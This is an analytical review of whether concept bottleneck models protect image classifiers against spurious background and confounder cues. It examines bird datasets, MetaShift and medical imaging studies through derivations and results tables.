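| Model | Birds misidentified, original photographs | Birds misidentified, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% |
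| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The CBMs' lead of 13 to 14.5 points on TravelingBirds is much larger than the variation between training runs (two standard deviations are below 2 points). But the CBMs misidentified almost half of the birds, and their error rates were 24 to 28 points higher than on the original photographs.

It's hard to say how much of that increase comes from the shuffle. The models in the two columns learned from different pictures, and a bird with cut edges and the wrong lighting may be harder to identify against any background. Separating the two effects would also require testing the models on birds pasted into their usual scenes.

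The concept scores also got worse when the backgrounds changed. The CBMs got 3% of the concepts wrong on the original photographs, or three to four of the 112 attributes per bird, and 7% wrong on TravelingBirds, or roughly eight per bird. The new backgrounds could only have made a CBM's answers worse by changing those scores.

### Each background still gives away every concept

If 20 species have red wings, the training set shows red wings in 20 types of scene. Red wings are therefore only weakly linked to any one scene, so Koh and colleagues expected the concept predictor to rely less on the scene.

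However, sharing concepts between species doesn't make them independent of the background, because every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels. In the training set, a forest path in the background identifies the bird as a cuckoo, which determines all its labels. A network could therefore predict every concept label in the training set perfectly by recognising only the scenes and ignoring the birds.

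It does reduce the correlation between a concept and any single background. Suppose there are $K$ equally common species and $m$ of them have the concept. Let $c$ be 1 for photographs with the concept, and let $b$ be 1 for photographs with the scene of one of those $m$ species. Then

$$\operatorname{corr}(c,b)=\frac{\frac1K-\frac{m}{K^2}}{\sqrt{\frac mK\left(1-\frac mK\right)\frac1K\left(1-\frac1K\right)}}=\sqrt{\frac{K-m}{m(K-1)}}.$$

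With $K=200$ and $m=20$, the correlation is about 0.21. For a concept shared by only ten species, the minimum Koh and colleagues allowed, it is 0.31. The species label has $m=1$ and a correlation of 1.

But if $b$ is 1 for any of the 20 scenes instead of one, its correlation with the concept is 1 again. So sharing a concept among species only makes the background rule longer. A network can identify cuckoos by their background if it recognises forest paths, but to identify red wings that way it has to recognise 20 unrelated scenes, while a red wing looks much the same in all of them. The training set has about 30 photographs per species, so the network gets about 600 examples of a red wing and only about 30 of each scene that goes with it. The CBM's protection depends on the wing being easier to learn than the list of scenes.

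The list may not be much harder to learn, because all 112 concept predictors share one network. Once that network can recognise the 200 scenes, a single linear layer can turn them into the right concept lists. A CBM that did this for only some scenes would be partly protected against changed backgrounds, as the 2020 models were.

One could test this by making the background rule simpler without changing the birds. If all 20 species with red wings had forest scenes in training, and no other species did, the network would need only one scene detector for that concept. If the difficulty of the rule protects a CBM, its red-wing score should then become much less reliable when the scenes change.

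### What the concept scores respond to

Koh and colleagues' explanation also assumes that a network learns about wings by looking at wings. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, checked this on the original photographs, which researchers call CUB. They trained concept predictors on the class-level labels and limited how much of the photograph each internal feature could draw on. Then they measured how often a simple linear classifier could name the species from the concept scores:

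| Area each feature can draw on | Concept accuracy | Species named correctly from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

A 33-pixel patch is large enough to predict most attributes, yet limiting the network to such patches removed much of the species information from its scores. That information must have come from a wider view, which could include the rest of the bird, its pose or the background. (The networks also differ in other ways, so Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the comparison as an exact measurement.)

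The patches also show which part of the photograph produced a score. For concepts about the head, the highest-scoring patch was near the head 80% of the time. For concepts about the body, it was near the body only 18% of the time, and the network mostly used the head instead. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the same design on labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

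Class-level labels encourage this because anything that identifies the species also predicts all of its concepts. A bird's head is often distinctive, so the network can use it to predict concepts about the wing, tail and belly. That does little harm when only the background changes, because the head moves with the bird. In TravelingBirds, though, the background identifies the species just as well as the head does. The labels don't favor either cue, so which one the network relies on must depend on which is easier to learn.

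### How much of the correlation a concept inherits

With only two classes, a simple rule gives the strength of the association between a concept and the background. Let $y$ be the label, $c$ a concept and $b$ the background, each with two values. Assume that $c$ and $b$ are independent given $y$, so among birds of the same class, the concept is equally common on both backgrounds.

Because $y$ has only two values, the average of $c$ for each value of $y$ lies on a straight line with slope $\operatorname{cov}(c,y)/\operatorname{var}(y)$. The same is true of $b$. Since $c$ and $b$ vary together only through $y$, their covariance is the product of the two slopes and the variance of $y$:

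$$\operatorname{cov}(c,b)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(c,y)\,\operatorname{cov}(y,b)}{\operatorname{var}(y)}.$$

Dividing both sides by the standard deviations of $c$ and $b$ gives

$$\operatorname{corr}(c,b)=\operatorname{corr}(c,y)\cdot\operatorname{corr}(y,b).$$

Suppose the label has a correlation of 0.9 with the background and 0.6 with the concept. The concept's correlation with the background is then $0.6\times0.9=0.54$. If both values of each variable are equally common, a standard model that used only the background would mispredict the label on 5% of the training photographs, while a concept predictor that did the same would mispredict the concept on 23%. Training therefore pushes the concept predictor more strongly to use the bird itself.

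If a concept matches the label exactly, its correlation with the background is $1\times0.9=0.9$, the same as the label's, so replacing the label with that concept gives no protection against a changed background. The most predictive concepts, which a designer would most like to include, therefore protect least. A concept whose correlation with the label is 0.2 has a correlation of only $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ with the background, but it is little help in predicting the label.

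A set of moderately predictive concepts can avoid this trade-off. If nine concepts are independent given the label and each agrees with it 80% of the time (a correlation of 0.6), their majority vote is correct 98% of the time. Each concept's correlation with the background is only 0.54. But the vote helps only if the concept predictors rely mostly on the bird. If all nine rely on the background, an unusual background biases them all in the same direction, and the vote can't cancel their mistakes.

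Class-level concept labels remove this protection if the task is to distinguish the two classes they describe, because any concept that differs between those classes then matches the task label exactly.

### Coloured backgrounds

A later test used backgrounds that were much easier to recognise. In *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) pasted the birds onto plain colours. Each species had its own random colour, which appeared behind the bird in 80% of its training photographs. One test set kept the 80% rate and another reduced it to 30%.

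They compared existing models with their own coop-CBM. During training, its concept predictor also predicts the species directly, but the final species prediction still comes from the concepts alone. A second version adds a penalty that pushes the network to give similar internal features to photographs that share a concept value, and different features to those that don't.

| Model | Accuracy, colours match 80% of the time | Accuracy, colours match 30% of the time |
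|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 86.9% | 27.7% |
| Independent CBM | 81.1% | 30.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 81.2% | 30.8% |
| Joint CBM | 83.6% | 32.9% |
| Coop-CBM | 84.9% | 35.4% |
| Coop-CBM with the penalty | 85.8% | 36.2% |

Every CBM did better than the standard model when the colours changed, but the three original designs led by only 3 to 5 points. The reported uncertainty is 2 to 3 points for most of the models, so a lead of 3 points could be due to chance. All the models lost about 50 points or more.

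The smaller advantage fits the idea that CBMs are protected when the background rule is hard to learn. A network can detect a plain colour far more easily than it can tell a forest path from other scenes, so the link between 20 colours and red wings may be easy to learn. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The standard model was right on 86.9% of birds when 80% had matching colours, so it must have been right on at least 34.5% of the birds whose colours didn't match. On a test set with 30% matching colours, it should therefore have scored at least $30+0.7\times34.5\approx54\%$, but it scored 27.7%. The two test sets must therefore differ in more than how often the colours match. For example, the mismatched birds might have unfamiliar colours in the first set and other species' colours in the second. The ranking of the models may still be right,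 but the size of the drop doesn't measure the effect of reducing the share of matching colours from 80% to 30%.

### Waterbirds

Researchers often test methods for handling spurious correlations on Waterbirds, a simpler dataset that groups the same cut-out birds into two classes, waterbirds and landbirds. In the usual version, 95% of the training photographs show a bird on the matching background, water or land. If the two classes were equally common, the label and the background would have a correlation of 0.9, as in the example above. In the test set, matching and mismatched backgrounds are equally common. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which here is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

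The product rule should apply reasonably well here. Each of the 200 species has an attribute list, so two waterbirds can have different concepts. The background depends on whether a bird is a waterbird rather than on its species.

Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024), in *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, trained an independent CBM on the 112 attributes. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 72.6% for a standard model also built on ResNet-50. They also trained a classifier to predict whether the background was land or water. It was right 90.1% of the time using the standard network and 53.0% of the time using the CBM's concept scores, where guessing would give 50%. Here the concept scores seem to describe the birds rather than their surroundings.

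Kim and colleagues got much worse results from two CBMs built on CLIP, with worst-group accuracies of 31.6% and 55.0%, although both models used only concepts about birds. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) found that dropping background concepts and retraining can help, but a list with no background concepts doesn't ensure that the scores ignore the background. For the 31.6% model, a classifier predicted the background from the concept scores with 72.8% accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that CLIP may have learned to associate waterbirds' features with water from its training photographs, or that the background may leak in because CLIP's scores are real numbers, while the CBM built without CLIP used yes-or-no values. The models differ in both respects, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

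Label quality mattered less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA, a language model that can process images, whether each bird had each of the 112 attributes. It found 92% of the attributes that were present, but only 21% of its "yes" answers were correct. A CBM trained on these labels had an average accuracy of only 83.8%, compared with 98.4% for the CBM with human labels, but its worst-group accuracy was still 80.8%. If LLaVA's mistakes depend little on the background, they make the concepts less useful without tying them to land or water.

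Other concept-based models still use the background. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a test that hid parts of 1,000 Waterbirds test images without retraining the model. Worst-group accuracy was 70.5% with the full image, 78.1% with only the regions the model had selected as relevant, and 30.3% with only the rest. With only the rest, the model correctly classified more than 90% of the birds in each of two groups but only 30% and 35% in the other two, as expected if it was relying on the background. The model selected the regions itself, so the rest may include parts of birds.

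### Standard models trained to be robust

A standard model with ordinary training is a weak baseline, because researchers have developed several ways to make standard models rely less on a known cue. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, and needs to know which background each training photograph has. DFR (deep feature reweighting) trains a network in the ordinary way, then retrains only its last layer on data in which the groups are balanced. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 91.4% for Group DRO and 92.9% for DFR, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training.

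*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) uses neither background labels nor concept labels. It adds small modules to a standard network. For each photograph, these modules choose which regions of the network's internal feature maps to keep, and the network sets the other regions to zero before it classifies the bird. For these datasets, an extra loss term gradually reduces the share of each map that the modules can keep, to 25% or 35%. The paper applies this method to ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer network.

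| Model | Extra labels for training | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 (Kim and colleagues) | none | 72.6% |
| Standard ConvNeXt-tiny (Alshami and colleagues) | none | 81.6% |
| CBM on ResNet-50 (Kim and colleagues) | 112 attributes | 85.0% |
| Group DRO | backgrounds | 91.4% |
| ConvNeXt-tiny with masking (Alshami and colleagues) | none | 92.7% |
| DFR | backgrounds, for part of the data | 92.9% |

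Concept labels help on Waterbirds, but other methods do better and need fewer labels. Switching to a newer network gave a standard model about three quarters of the CBM's advantage. Noting whether a photograph shows land or water is also much less work than labelling attributes.

The main argument for concept labels is that nobody has to know the misleading cue in advance. Someone who doesn't suspect the background can't label it for Group DRO. But Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully test this advantage, because they used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training each model, which requires knowing the groups. Alshami and colleagues' masking method also trains without background labels, so this argument doesn't favour concept labels over masking.

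### TravelingBirds with newer networks

Several groups have tested newer concept models on TravelingBirds. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared several of them using the same backbone (the pretrained network that processes the image), ResNet-18. With all 112 concepts and no user corrections, ProbCBM was the most accurate model on the shuffled backgrounds. It represents a concept by a vector and estimates how uncertain its prediction is.

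Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think ProbCBM did well because it builds on one fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent". Fixed vectors leave less room for information about the scene than vectors computed separately for each image. But the team also trained ProbCBM sequentially and several of its competitors jointly. The 2020 results suggest that this difference matters little, because the joint and sequential CBMs had similar error rates on TravelingBirds. Still, the experiment doesn't isolate the fixed vectors as the cause.

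When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues made the concept set incomplete by keeping only 22 of the 112 concepts, their own model, MixCEM, did best. It adds information from the image to the fixed vectors, but adds less when its concept predictions are uncertain.

*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports the highest accuracy here for a concept model on TravelingBirds, 58.4%. The model, ECBM, learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a species fit together, then looks for the best combination. The paper compares it with the 2020 results, which came from an older backbone, so some of the improvement may be due to the backbone. Alshami and colleagues' results for standard models show how much the backbone can matter:

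| Model | Backbone | Accuracy on TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model (Koh and colleagues) | Inception-v3 | 37.3% |
| CBMs (Koh and colleagues) | Inception-v3 | 50.4–51.8% |
| ECBM | ResNet-101 | 58.4% |
| Standard model (Alshami and colleagues) | ResNet-101 | 19.5% |
| Standard model (Alshami and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 50.2% |
| Standard model (Alshami and colleagues) | ConvNeXt-tiny | 59.5% |
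| Standard model with masking (Alshami and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 65.2% |
| Standard model with masking (Alshami and colleagues) | ConvNeXt-tiny | 77.4% |

A standard ResNet-50 did about as well as the 2020 CBMs, while a standard ConvNeXt-tiny beat them by about 8 points and slightly beat ECBM. With masking, ConvNeXt-tiny correctly identified 77.4% of the birds, compared with 87.8% on the original photographs. The 77.4% is from the best of four versions, and the worst reached 71.0%.

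The gap in the ResNet-101 rows, 58.4% for the concept model against 19.5%, is weak evidence for concept labels because the two figures come from different research groups. ResNet-101 also scored 30 points below ResNet-50, which is strange because ResNet-50 is a smaller network of the same family. Alshami and colleagues used the same learning rate for both when they added masking, and their training settings may have suited ResNet-101 badly.

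It isn't obvious why masking works on TravelingBirds, because the scene predicts the species perfectly in training, so the modules could keep the scene and discard the bird. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network that must select among features keeps those that generalise best. Pretraining may also help. All their backbones were pretrained to classify objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may recognise birds more readily than scenes. If so, masking, like concept labels, can make the bird the easier cue to use without breaking the link between scene and species in the training data.

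The advantage CBMs had in 2020 therefore doesn't hold against standard models with newer backbones. It may still hold when both models have the same new backbone, since a CBM built on ConvNeXt-tiny might improve as much as the standard model did. None of these studies makes that comparison. The closest is Kim and colleagues' test on Waterbirds, where both models used ResNet-50 and the CBM led by 12 points.

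## Does the protection extend to everyday photographs and medical images?

The protection extends partly to both. CBMs have beaten standard models on photographs of pets and vehicles, and on x-rays and skin lesions where researchers had planted a misleading cue. But most of these CBMs had an advantage over the 2020 bird models because their concept predictors were trained on other data, in which nobody had tied the cue to the label.

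### Concepts and cues as directions

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's second theorem covers training data that contain a confounder. A confounder here is something that affects the image and is also associated with the label, such as whether a photograph was taken indoors. The theorem treats each confounder as a direction in CLIP's embedding space, as it does each concept.

Let $c$ be a concept direction and $z_1,\dots,z_k$ the confounder directions. If the label predictor is a least-squares fit to this one concept's score, the theorem states that

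$$\lVert\text{bias}\rVert\;\propto\;\big\lVert(\langle c,z_1\rangle,\dots,\langle c,z_k\rangle)\big\rVert,$$

so the bias is zero only if $c$ is at right angles to every confounder direction.

Suppose the only confounder is whether a cat is indoors, and moving it indoors adds $ez$ to its embedding $v$. The concept score changes from $\langle c,v\rangle$ to $\langle c,v\rangle+e\langle c,z\rangle$. If the "whiskers" direction $c$ is at right angles to the "indoors" direction $z$, the added term is zero, and the cat gets the same whisker score on a sofa as on a lawn.

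The proof is less convincing than the idea. It starts from a standard result about leaving a variable out of a regression, where the bias depends on the correlation between the confounder and the concept score in the data. It then replaces that correlation with the overlap $\langle c,z\rangle$, which can be very different. If most of the cats in the training set are indoors, whisker scores will be higher in indoor photographs even when the two directions are at right angles (by the same product rule that applied to birds and backgrounds). A label predictor can still use such a score safely, because whiskers are the same evidence about the animal in both places. So the overlap is a good guide to how much a change of scene disturbs a score, but it doesn't measure the regression bias in the theorem.

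The theorem also covers only one concept at a time. For example, the concepts $c_1=a+0.1z$ and $c_2=a-0.1z$ each overlap only slightly with the confounder $z$, but $5(c_1-c_2)=z$, so a label predictor with large enough weights can recover $z$ exactly. A long list of concepts that each overlap slightly with the confounder is therefore safe only if something prevents the label predictor from combining them this way.

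### Cats indoors, dogs outdoors

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tested the idea on MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by what else is in the picture. They trained models to tell cats from dogs using 1,700 images, mostly of indoor cats and outdoor dogs. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs made up 0%, 1%, 7% or 13% of the training set. The CBM was more accurate than a linear classifier on the full CLIP embedding, and its lead grew as the training set became more unbalanced. Both results held when they replaced the linear label predictor with a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour method.

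The researchers had checked by hand that the concept set contained nothing about the environment. This check mattered because their automatic filter keeps any concept that reduces the error on held-out training data, and with these training data it would easily have kept "sofa". All 25 of GPT-4's suggestions described the animals, with phrases such as "floppy ears" and "bushy tail", so there was apparently nothing to remove. That was partly luck, since GPT-4 suggested "water habitat" for frogs in their CIFAR-10 experiment.

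The check is fairly mild help, because someone can see that "floppy ears" describes a dog without knowing that the backgrounds are misleading. But it covers only the concepts' names, and CLIP's scores could still depend on the background, as they did on Waterbirds.

They measured how much their concepts overlap with "indoor" and "outdoor". The overlap averaged 0.80, which they call small next to an average of 1.65 between concepts, but the two numbers are hard to compare. They rescaled the overlaps, presumably to lie between 0 and 1, and then took the length of the vector of overlaps. A vector with two such entries can't be longer than $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the 1.65 must come from vectors with more entries, which tend to be longer anyway. An overlap of 0.80 out of a possible 1.41 doesn't look especially small.

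### Dogs on shelves

In another 12 tasks, the test photographs showed a setting that was absent from training. The models learned to tell cats from dogs, buses from trucks, or elephants from horses, with four training sets for each pair. For example, the cats were always on sofas or beds, while the dogs were with bikes and benches in one training set and with boats and surfboards in another. The CBM beat the linear classifier on all 12 tasks, usually by more than 10 points and sometimes by more than 50.

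However, every test set contained only one of the two classes, so a model that gave that class as its answer every time would have scored 100%. The cat-and-dog models were all tested on photographs of dogs with shelves, the vehicle models on trucks with aeroplanes, and the rest on horses in barns.

Suppose a classifier gets 60% of dogs and 60% of cats right. Shifting its threshold could give it 90% of the dogs and 30% of the cats. Its average over the two classes would still be 60%, but its score on this test would rise by 30 points. The CBM may have ignored the misleading scenes, or it may just have had a stronger tendency to predict "dog". Test photographs of cats in unfamiliar places would have distinguished these explanations. The 12 tasks also overlap, since the four for each pair use the same test photographs and the same training photographs of the other class, so they are closer to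 three independent experiments than to 12.

Another test avoids the one-class problem. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar trained on 750 CIFAR-10 images and tested on ImageNet photographs of the same ten kinds of object. The CBM scored 78.8% and the linear classifier 70.4%.

That gap may have little to do with the change of dataset. The classifier had 512 features and only 750 training images. If it was the same unpenalised regression as in the paper's other CIFAR-10 experiment, its excess error under the linear theory would be $512/(750-513)\approx2.2$ times the noise, compared with $50/(750-51)\approx0.07$ times for a model with 50 complete concepts. The CBM might have had a similar lead on new CIFAR-10 images. Without a figure for that lead, we can't tell how much of the 8-point gap comes from robustness and how much from needing fewer training examples.

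### Reversing the link between patient and diagnosis

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed medical test in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. They built ten datasets, five of chest x-rays and five of skin lesions, each with two classes and one confounder. The x-ray confounders were the patient's sex, age, race and position (standing or lying down), and which of two public collections the x-ray came from. The skin confounders were sex, age, skin colour, the lesion's place on the body, and the hospital.

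In the training data, the confounder predicts the diagnosis perfectly. For instance, every x-ray with a partly collapsed lung might come from a man and every x-ray with fluid around the lung from a woman. The test set reverses this pairing. A model that recognised only the patient's sex would score 100% on new images with the training pairing and 0% on the test set. Guessing scores 50%, so a score below 50% means the model relies more on the confounder than on the disease.

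This is harsher than Waterbirds because no training image breaks the pairing, so Group DRO and DFR would have no such images to give more weight.

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues call their model KnoBo. They built it in three steps:

- GPT-4 read passages retrieved from medical documents and turned them into 150 yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there lung opacity?" These are the concepts.
- A language model read up to 2,000 radiologists' reports per concept and noted whether each one mentioned it. A simple classifier then learned to predict the concept from the matching x-ray. These x-rays came from a third collection, so the concept predictors never met the artificial pairing.
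- A linear label predictor learned the diagnosis from the 150 concept scores, using the confounded data. A penalty pushed each weight towards a sign that a language model had chosen in advance, e.g. positive if the concept should make the diagnosis more likely.

No collection of reports existed for the skin images, so GPT-4V wrote descriptions of 56,590 of them.

The comparison models, which included LaBo and PCBM-h (a hybrid with a side channel), used image networks with the same additional training data. The most useful comparison is LSL, which trains the image network on KnoBo's concept annotations but then fits an ordinary linear classifier to the network's features, with no bottleneck. In the table, "same" means the pairing used in training, and "reversed" means the opposite pairing. The "ordinary" columns give the average accuracy on ten other datasets with random splits and no planted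 confounder.

| Model | X-rays, same | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, ordinary | Skin, same | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model (ViT-L/14) | 96.7% | 17.0% | 70.2% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 84.3% |
| Linear classifier on fixed features | 95.2% | 30.7% | 73.8% | 91.9% | 52.1% | 82.8% |
| LSL | 86.9% | 55.1% | 67.0% | 88.9% | 59.1% | 77.2% |
| PCBM-h | 95.2% | 30.6% | 74.7% | 92.2% | 52.0% | 81.7% |
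| LaBo | 93.5% | 34.8% | 72.1% | 89.9% | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 73.1% | 86.0% | 70.5% | 78.1% |

KnoBo beat the standard model on the reversed pairings by 41.8 points for x-rays and 22.9 for skin lesions. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on images with the same pairing as the training data, so they did not use the reversed groups to make that choice.

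The x-ray average combines very different results. On the reversed pairings, KnoBo scored 79% when the confounder was sex or race, but only 52% when it was the source collection, 45% when it was the patient's position and 39% when it was age. It still followed position and age more than the disease. The standard model scored only 0.1% to 3.2% on the last three confounders.

### Separating the bottleneck from the outside help

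KnoBo differs from the standard model in having a bottleneck, concept labels from outside data, and a prior on the weights that comes from a language model. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues removed some of these parts. The table below gives each model's average accuracy on the two pairings, which is also its expected accuracy in a population where the confounder and the diagnosis are unrelated.

| Model | X-rays | Skin lesions |
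|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on fixed features | 62.9% | 72.0% |
| LSL (concept data, no bottleneck) | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| KnoBo without the penalty on weights | about 69.8% | about 77.8% |
| KnoBo with CLIP scores instead of trained concept predictors | about 69.7% | about 76.6% |
| KnoBo | 74.3% | 78.3% |

On x-rays, the concept data alone raised the average by 8 points. The bottleneck added to that gain only with the penalty, and without the penalty KnoBo scored about a point below LSL. On skin lesions, the bottleneck seems to matter more, since KnoBo scored almost 4 points above LSL even without the penalty.

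The bottleneck is still useful despite the x-ray result, because the penalty needs named concepts to work. A language model can judge whether "fluid at the lung base" should count for or against a diagnosis, but it can't do so for an unnamed feature of an image network. LSL also gave up more accuracy for its robustness, scoring 67.0% on ordinary x-rays, compared with 73.6% for KnoBo without the penalty.

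The label predictor is the only part of KnoBo that learns from the confounded data, and the penalty helps by limiting how much the predictor can learn from them. This effect has little to do with the data being images. In the extreme case, a label predictor that used only the language model's signs couldn't learn the planted association, because it wouldn't use the confounded labels.

A narrow layer isn't enough by itself. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues gave a linear classifier as many randomly selected image features as KnoBo had concepts, and KnoBo still did better.

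The medical literature contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The average for x-rays was 72.9% with concepts that GPT-4 wrote without reading any documents, 74.3% with concepts from PubMed articles, and 72.0% with concepts from textbooks. On skin lesions, the concepts GPT-4 wrote unaided did as well as those from PubMed.

KnoBo also performed almost as well with far fewer concept labels. With 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000, the x-ray average fell by less than 2 points, to 72.5%. This reduced the total from 300,000 report labels to 15,000, all produced by a language model. A large collection of images with reports is harder to obtain, and none exists for many rare conditions.

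Anyone checking for confounders would have removed some of the skin concepts. In one of the ten datasets, the confounder is whether the lesion is on the head or an extremity, yet the concepts included "Is the lesion located on the surface of extremities?" and a question about the face and scalp. Medical students who reviewed the list marked both as irrelevant to diagnosis.

### What the bottleneck throws away

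On images with the training pairing, KnoBo was 7 points less accurate than the standard model for x-rays and almost 10 points less accurate for skin lesions. Part of the gap exists because KnoBo ignores the confounder, not because it loses medical information. A model that uses the confounder gets extra answers right as long as the pairing holds.

The ordinary datasets are a better measure of what the concepts leave out. On x-rays, KnoBo was within a point of the linear classifier and 3 points ahead of the standard model, but on skin lesions it was 6 points behind the standard model. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues attribute the skin result to the data used to learn the concepts, which was smaller and poorer, with descriptions written by GPT-4V instead of doctors. If they are right, much of the loss comes from errors in recognizing the concepts rather than from an incomplete list of them.

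Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the pairing fails where people use the model. Let $q$ be the fraction of patients who go against it. On x-rays, the standard model's expected accuracy is $96.7-79.7q$ and KnoBo's is $89.7-30.9q$. They are equal when

$$q=\frac{96.7-89.7}{79.7-30.9}\approx0.14.$$

So KnoBo is more accurate if at least one patient in seven goes against the training pairing. For skin lesions the break-even point is about 30%. Both figures are for models trained on data with no exceptions. If the training data included some, the standard model would probably do better on the reversed cases, and the break-even point would rise.

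An earlier medical CBM seems to have lost more accuracy in exchange for robustness. In *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for clinical concepts and scored them with a vision-language model. Their CBM substantially outperformed standard image encoders on datasets with strong confounders. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (2024) reports that the confounder in four of their benchmarks was age, gender or hospital system, and that the competitors included methods designed for robustness. But Yang, Gandhi and colleagues describe the CBM's accuracy on data like its training data as "severely reduced".

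One possible reason is that CLIP's similarity scores are a poor way to identify medical findings. In KnoBo's own experiments, replacing the trained concept predictors with CLIP scores lowered accuracy from 73.1% to 70.1% on ordinary x-rays and from 78.1% to 70.2% on ordinary skin-lesion images.

Even perfect readings of the listed concepts can leave out useful information. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, describe a network that had learned to use a narrowed windpipe, called a saber-sheath trachea, as a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The sign is genuine, but they expect that most clinicians, if asked which features a model should use, would mention over-inflated lungs and forget the windpipe. A strict CBM built from the clinicians' list could not use that sign.

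### Letting some of the image back in

Adding a side channel, a possible remedy, gave no protection on the reversed x-rays. PCBM-h, which fits a CBM and then fits a second model to the CBM's errors, scored 30.6%, almost the same as the linear classifier without concepts (30.7%). The second model learned the confounder, because in these data the confounder explains everything the concepts miss.

Wang and colleagues looked for a side channel that would admit useful findings but not shortcuts. Let $C$ be the known concepts, $U$ the useful information that nobody listed, and $S$ the shortcut. Suppose that $Y=C+U$, and that $S$ always equals $C$ in the training data. Then

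$$\hat Y=(1-t)\,C+U+t\,S$$

fits the training data perfectly for any value of $t$. Choosing the smallest weights gives $t=0.5$, so half of the weight that belongs to the concept goes to the shortcut. A CBM avoids $S$ but also loses $U$.

Their simpler method, CCM RES, trains a CBM and then a second model on the CBM's errors, much like PCBM-h. In the example, only $U$ remains after fitting $C$, so $S$ does not help the second model. This works only if $U$ and $S$ are uncorrelated.

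Their other method, CCM EYE, trains one label predictor on the concepts and the image features together. It adds a penalty that makes image features more expensive to use:

$$J=\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1+\sqrt{\lVert\theta_x\rVert_1^2+\lVert\theta_c\rVert_2^2},$$

where $\theta_c$ are the weights on the concepts and $\theta_x$ the weights on everything else. A single weight of 1 costs 1 if it is on a concept and 2 if it is on another feature. In the example, the penalty is 2.41 for $t=0$, 3.08 for $t=0.5$ and 4 for $t=1$, so the model chooses $t=0$ and ignores the shortcut. It keeps $U$ because leaving it out would raise the prediction error. Wang and colleagues make the penalty as strong as they can without making the model significantly less accurate than a standard one on validation data that still contain the shortcut.

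They tested both methods on the bird photographs with a new kind of shortcut. They added visual noise to the images instead of changing the backgrounds. The amount of noise depended on the bird's concepts, so it gave clues to the species.

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
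| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The CBM was robust but scored about 4 points lower while the shortcut still worked. CCM RES and CCM EYE recovered those points and lost almost nothing when the shortcut disappeared. Giving the model the concepts along with the image produced most of the benefit, even without a penalty.

The test conditions were favourable in two ways. The concept predictor learned from images with the same level of noise for every species, so it could not learn the shortcut. The noise also contained no information about the species beyond what was already in the concepts. Wang and colleagues then relaxed both conditions. They trained the concept predictor on increasingly biased images, and in a separate test replaced more and more of the concepts with random numbers. Their methods outperformed the others in both tests until the corruption was extreme.

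The x-ray datasets of Yang, Gandhi and colleagues violate the second condition completely, because the diagnosis can be inferred from their confounder. CCM EYE would probably do poorly on them too. Its penalty has to leave accuracy on the biased data close to the standard model's. For x-rays the standard model reached almost 97% and KnoBo's concepts only about 90%, and using the confounder may be the only way to close that gap.

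Wang and colleagues also tried to detect fluid in the lungs on chest x-rays, after dropping patients from the training set until being male had a 0.65 correlation with the diagnosis. Their "concepts" were 2,048 features from a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, so this tests the penalty more than concept labels. All the models became much less accurate as the correlation in the test data weakened and then reversed. CCM EYE was the best throughout. It beat the CBM most clearly when the test data resembled the training data, and the other models most clearly when the correlation was negative.

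### Moving to another hospital

A planted confounder tests whether a model relies on one known cue, but moving to a new hospital changes many things at once, including the scanners, the patients and the way doctors assign labels. None of KnoBo's 20 datasets tests that kind of shift directly. In ten of them, the pairing between confounder and label is reversed at test time. The other ten are split at random, so their training and test images come from the same sources.

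*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several kinds of standard network on one x-ray collection and tested them on others. All of them did well on the collection they were trained on but consistently badly on the others. The size of the drop depended more on which two collections were involved than on the kind of network.

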